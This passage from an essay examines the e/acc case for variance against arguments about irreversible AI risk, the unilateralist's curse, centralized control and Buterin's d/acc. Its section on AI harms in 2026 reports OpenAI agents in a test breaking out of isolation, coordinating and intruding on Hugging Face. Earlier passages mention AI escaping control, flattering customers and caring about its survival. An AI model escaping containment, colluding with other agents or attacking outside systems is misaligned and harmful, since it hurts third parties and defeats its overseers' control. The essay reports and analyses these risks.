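The comparison with dogs holds as long as people control which AIs get copied and can see the traits they are choosing. But a customer may not notice a model's flattery the way a breeder notices a dog's bite, and a company may prefer a model that makes money at other people's expense. People may also have to compete with AIs for jobs, as breeders never did with dogs. If companies that hand decisions to AIs outgrow the ones that don't, the market will select for AIs that help companies win, whether or not people benefit. Fisher's theorem implies that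 greater variance would then only speed up selection in that direction.

Verdon conceded much of this on Manifold in 2026. He said that humans who stay biological and unchanged will gradually lose fitness and die out, while others will change their genes or merge with machines. He also expects some purely artificial beings with no tie to humanity. He hopes for symbiosis, and he warned that threatening to destroy AIs could start a conflict if they ever came to care about their own survival. He and Hendrycks therefore disagree less about where selection leads than about whether it would be a loss if something other than humans inherited the future. Jezos and bayeslord had already taken a side on this in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, where they declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

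### The case without the physics

The practical arguments for variance are that a wide search is valuable, planners know too little, and concentrated power is dangerous. An economist could defend all of them without thermodynamics.

Without the physics, though, Verdon loses his main reason for expecting civilization to keep growing and his reason for treating growth in energy use as good in itself. He also loses his argument that caring whether humans survive is parochial. Variance becomes a means to whatever people value, and they can reasonably want less of it where it threatens those things.

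## The objection from losses that cannot be undone

When a start-up goes bankrupt, its investors lose their money and its rivals carry on. Markets can learn from failure because most failures hurt mainly the people who took the bet, and everyone else can avoid repeating the mistake.

Critics of e/acc, many of whom work on AI safety, think some failures of advanced AI could harm people who had nothing to do with the project that caused them. For example, an AI might escape human control or help somebody make a deadly virus. If civilization could never recover, nobody would be able to copy the projects that did better.

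### How small risks add up

Suppose each project has a 0.1 percent chance of causing an irreversible shared loss. Civilization escapes only if all *N* projects avoid one:

total risk = 1 − 0.999^*N*

If each project independently has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a loss that cannot be undone, the chance that at least one does is about 1 percent for 10 projects, 9.5 percent for 100 and 63 percent for 1,000. Each of the thousand developers could still truthfully describe its own project as 99.9 percent safe. The benefits grow much more slowly than the risk. If project quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 1,000 projects is on average only about 7 points better than the best of 100.

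The formula assumes that the projects fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 1 percent chance that advanced AI is very hard to control, in which case each project has a 10 percent chance of disaster, and that otherwise there is no danger. Each project still has a 0.1 percent risk, but the total risk is now about 1 percent for either 100 or 1,000 projects. So people who think the danger lies mostly in the technology itself should worry more about whether anyone builds it than about how many projects there are.

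The formula also treats the risk as fixed and counts it only once. If 100 projects run the same risk every year, the total risk reaches 63 percent in ten years. But defenses may improve, and if each project's risk halves every year, the total never rises above about 18 percent.

### The most optimistic actor decides

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a further problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Several well-meaning groups can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing the genome of a dangerous virus. Each goes ahead if it thinks the benefits exceed the harm. Only one group has to think so for the step to happen, so the most optimistic group decides for all of them.

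Suppose the step's true value is −1, and each actor misjudges it by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which happens 16 percent of the time. If five actors judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − 0.84^5 = 0.58, or 58 percent

With 20 actors it is 97 percent. A majority vote among the five would approve the step only 3 percent of the time.

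The actors could reduce this risk without a central authority. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that they could discuss the decision first, or that each could become more cautious because it knows others face the same choice. In this example, five actors could bring their joint chance of a mistake back to 16 percent if each acted only when its estimate was above about 0.8, instead of above zero. But all five would have to do this, and a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't.

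Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If the step's true value were +1 and any of the five could block it, at least one would wrongly block it 58 percent of the time. Verdon worries about this mistake when he objects to licensing. Wrongly blocking a step is usually easier to correct than wrongly taking one, because people can approve a good idea later but can't recall a virus after its release.

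Bostrom took the argument further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning useful, or gray, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He asked what would have happened if physics had let anyone make a nuclear bomb from common materials, since a few people among billions would want to destroy a city.

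Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely, unless societies become much better at preventing crimes and at global governance. He didn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball, but he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. He counted the death of 15 percent of the world's people as devastation, so a civilization might recover from some of the disasters he had in mind. The hypothesis is still awkward for e/acc, because having many searchers speeds up the discovery of any black ball as well as the best designs.

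### Whether extinction counts as a loss

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was blunter in December 2023. He accused Verdon of advocating actions that Verdon himself expected would probably kill everyone, and of thinking this would be good. He agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, that the two sides hardly disagreed about which actions would lead to which outcomes, and that their dispute was over whether to want a future without people.

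Mowshowitz added that surveys found only a small minority of people who used the e/acc label, perhaps 15 percent, endorsed that position. His reading of Verdon also fits poorly with the later interviews, in which Verdon says he hopes that humans and machines will live in symbiosis. But Mowshowitz was right that this question has to be answered before the arithmetic. Someone content for machines to replace humanity can regard some of these disasters as progress, while everyone else in the movement needs another answer to the objection.

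### Can the two tails be separated?

On Manifold in July 2026, Hsu, who is sympathetic to Verdon, put a moderate form of the critics' position to him. Hsu said the critics would take as much variance as they could get "as long as we tune down the tail risk" of things going very badly for humans. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade". He thinks innovation has a fat tail, meaning that extreme results are common enough to dominate the total, and that eliminating variance also eliminates the tail where breakthroughs occur.

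This is true of some ways to reduce variance. If an authority makes every project more cautious, the bell curve narrows on both sides, and the great successes disappear along with the disasters. But the critics want to prevent only the disasters. Suppose that out of 1,000 projects, 10 would each benefit the world by 100 points, 10 would each harm it by 100 points, and the rest would make no difference. The total is zero. If a safety test stops eight of the disasters and mistakenly stops three of the breakthroughs, the total rises to 500. If it stops equal numbers of both, the total stays at zero.

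So the trade is possible if people can tell the two kinds of project apart in advance, or can keep a failure small. Drug companies keep failures small by testing a new drug on a few dozen volunteers before selling it to millions. A dangerous drug then harms few people, and a good one still reaches everybody, though later.

AI is harder to sort because the same skill can lead to both very good and very bad outcomes. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank fix it or a thief use it. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to separate these uses by removing cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, still well above its predecessor's 33 percent.

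The removal lowered the score, but general progress had added about six times as many points. This partly supports Verdon, since hacking ability seems to come largely from the same improvements that make a model useful. It doesn't show that the tails are inseparable, because Moonshot tried only one method, and a test score doesn't measure how much damage anyone would do. Moonshot also published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, in November. Other people can now try to train the missing skill back in, and Moonshot can't recall the copies.

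Verdon also compared the choice to investing, saying on Manifold that people who stay out of the market keep their money safe, while those who take calculated risks see their wealth compound. But compounding works only for investors who avoid ruin. Suppose somebody stakes everything each year on a bet with a 95 percent chance of doubling the money and a 5 percent chance of losing it all. The average return is 90 percent a year, yet after 50 years the investor has a 92 percent chance of being broke. Sensible investors keep some money back, but civilization can't easily do the same while everybody lives on one planet. The Mars settlements Verdon wants would help with an asteroid, but might not help with a hostile AI that could travel there too.

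### Verdon's case against control

Verdon has good reason to distrust estimates of the danger, but uncertainty doesn't make the risk zero. If 100 independent projects all carry the same risk of causing an irreversible loss, and that risk is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 1 percent, the chance that at least one of them causes such a loss is about 1 percent in the first case and 63 percent in the second. The overall chance is the average of the two, about 32 percent.

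He also thinks fear can bring about what people are afraid of, which he calls "hyperstition". On Manifold, he gave the example of people obsessed with bioweapons who start to explore designs close to the ones they fear, and then a laboratory leak releases a virus. This is a reasonable warning about some safety research, but in giving it he also concedes the critics' main point, that one laboratory's accident can hurt the whole world. The obvious remedy is not to run certain experiments, which means less variance.

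Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. Hsu argued that if everyone else stopped and Singapore kept building AI, Singapore would win. Controls would therefore have to cover the whole planet, and whoever ran them would have power over the rest of humanity. Verdon agreed and added that the authorities would have to ban entire branches of knowledge.

Hsu's argument depends on Singapore being able to build the AI alone. As long as the most advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips from a few suppliers, the countries that control those supplies could hold Singapore back without governing it. Countries have also cooperated without a world government before, as when they phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But they had much less to gain from cheating then, and controlling AI will become harder as computing gets cheaper. If Verdon's company succeeds in making AI 10,000 times more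 energy-efficient, his argument about enforcement will be considerably stronger.

His best reply is that central control could itself cause an irreversible loss. Most dictatorships have ended through war, revolt or a struggle over succession. A government whose AI watched everybody and shaped what they believed might prevent all three.

If 100 independent projects each have a 0.1 percent risk of irreversible loss, their combined risk is 9.5 percent, so one central project is safer only if its own risk from all causes is lower than that. If its risk of an accident is also 0.1 percent, its risk of permanent tyranny must be below about 9.4 percent. Someone who puts the risk of tyranny at 5 percent should choose the central project over 100 independent ones, but not over 30.

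The break-even point rises with the number of independent projects, from 1 percent against 10 to 63 percent against 1,000. If the danger lies mostly in the technology itself, as in the correlated example, the break-even point is only about 1 percent even against 1,000. The comparison also slightly overstates the case for decentralization, because it leaves out the chance that one of the hundred projects pulls ahead and sets up a tyranny of its own.

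Verdon thinks a civilization that stops advancing faces an irreversible loss too. He imagined a controlled society that neglects its technology until an asteroid wipes it out. That is a good reason to develop the technology eventually, but not to hurry, because an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth only about once in 100 million years. A century's delay would add a risk of about one in a million.

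### Buterin's third position

People may also want neither open access to a dangerous technology nor a monopoly on it. In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023) described polls he had run on three platforms about a technology too dangerous to leave open to everyone. He asked whether people would rather see it monopolized or delayed for ten years. Large majorities preferred the delay, whichever monopolist he named.

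Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was surprised, and worried that people were forgetting how much harm a decade's delay does. He pointed out that on a chart of life expectancy over the past century, even the world wars look small beside the improvement. But he thinks the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. Some inventions protect people from other inventions, and he doesn't expect people pursuing profit to choose them automatically. For example, someone who pays for clean air in a building also protects strangers who would otherwise catch a virus from the people inside.

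He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. It would speed up the development of technology that protects against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation. He expects places that are easy to defend to be freer. He compares islands, whose people could be open-minded and interested in trade, with the Mongolian steppes, where people had to conquer or be conquered.

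d/acc lowers the risk of each project instead of the number of projects. If better defenses stopped nine out of ten disasters before they spread, the total risk from 100 projects would fall from 9.5 percent to about 1 percent. Closing 90 of the projects would reduce the risk by the same amount. But defenses may arrive too late, especially if AI improves quickly.

Buterin has therefore also proposed an emergency brake. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he described AI chips that would keep running only if three international bodies gave their approval every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could use it to favor some chip owners over others. Basu (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI Data* that Buterin said in March 2026 that a way to cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent would be better than the complete halt to AI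 data centers that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted. A brake like this would fit Verdon's view that very few bits of control should come from the top, though he would probably dislike its power to cut or stop computing.

Buterin and Verdon debated on March 25, 2026, in a16z crypto's podcast episode *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). They discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration, whether slowing AI is realistic, and how open source might affect who benefits. According to a summary from the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Buterin argued for defensive, decentralized infrastructure to safeguard civilization, and Verdon replied that broad acceleration is the best way to counter monopoly.

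Verdon and Buterin both fear concentrated power and rely on defense. Verdon said on Manifold that the antidote to harmful AI is better AI that strengthens computer systems and human biology. But he expects general progress to produce these defenses, while Buterin thinks people have to choose to develop them. Even well-equipped defenders can lose if an attack needs to succeed only once, so Verdon needs some reason to expect defense to keep up without special help.

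Buterin doesn't trust a supposedly responsible monopoly either. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 2026), he criticized a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep available, in which safety-minded companies race ahead, pause when AI is about to become really dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin objected that this is in practice the same as a nationalist race for dominance, since both rely on the good side getting there first. He suspects that in the average conflict both sides have equally good reasons to think they are right. This is close to the unilateralist's curse, because every company that trusts its own judgment will decide that it should be the one to race.

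### AI harms in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, investigated and found in August that hundreds of agents had joined in, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from one another. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that agents had begun to break loose inside OpenAI in May, and that the July attack was much worse than the first announcements implied.

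The break-in harmed a company that had no part in the test, so an AI project's failures can hurt people outside the project. The agents also cooperated, which shows that the risks from many AI systems may not be independent. But the world recovered, and we can't tell from the break-in how likely an irreversible loss is. The break-in doesn't clearly favor central control, either. It happened at one of the richest and most closely watched AI companies, which makes it harder to assume that a single central project would have only a 0.1 percent risk of an accident.

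A good record so far is also weak evidence of safety. If 100 independent projects each had a 0.1 percent risk of ending civilization, there would still be about a 90 percent chance that none of them did. The record also cannot include a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to study it.

Software flaws offer a much larger sample. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, but found that attackers still exploited only about 1.4 percent of the flaws. This is somewhat reassuring, since defenders can fix the flaws they know about. But a steady share of twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited flaws, or about 1,400. The average is also little help in judging a fat tail, in which one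 flaw in software that everybody uses could do more damage than all the others together.

By December, the US government and several large companies were urging a rapid move to new encryption after AI made advances in code-breaking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warned that AI will gain abilities nobody has thought of, some of which could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. Anthropic and OpenAI said on December 5 that they had restricted access to their findings. If a hundred independent projects had made the same discoveries, any one of them could have published before people had time to upgrade. The secrecy gave the public some protection, but it also meant that only a few companies and one government had the knowledge.
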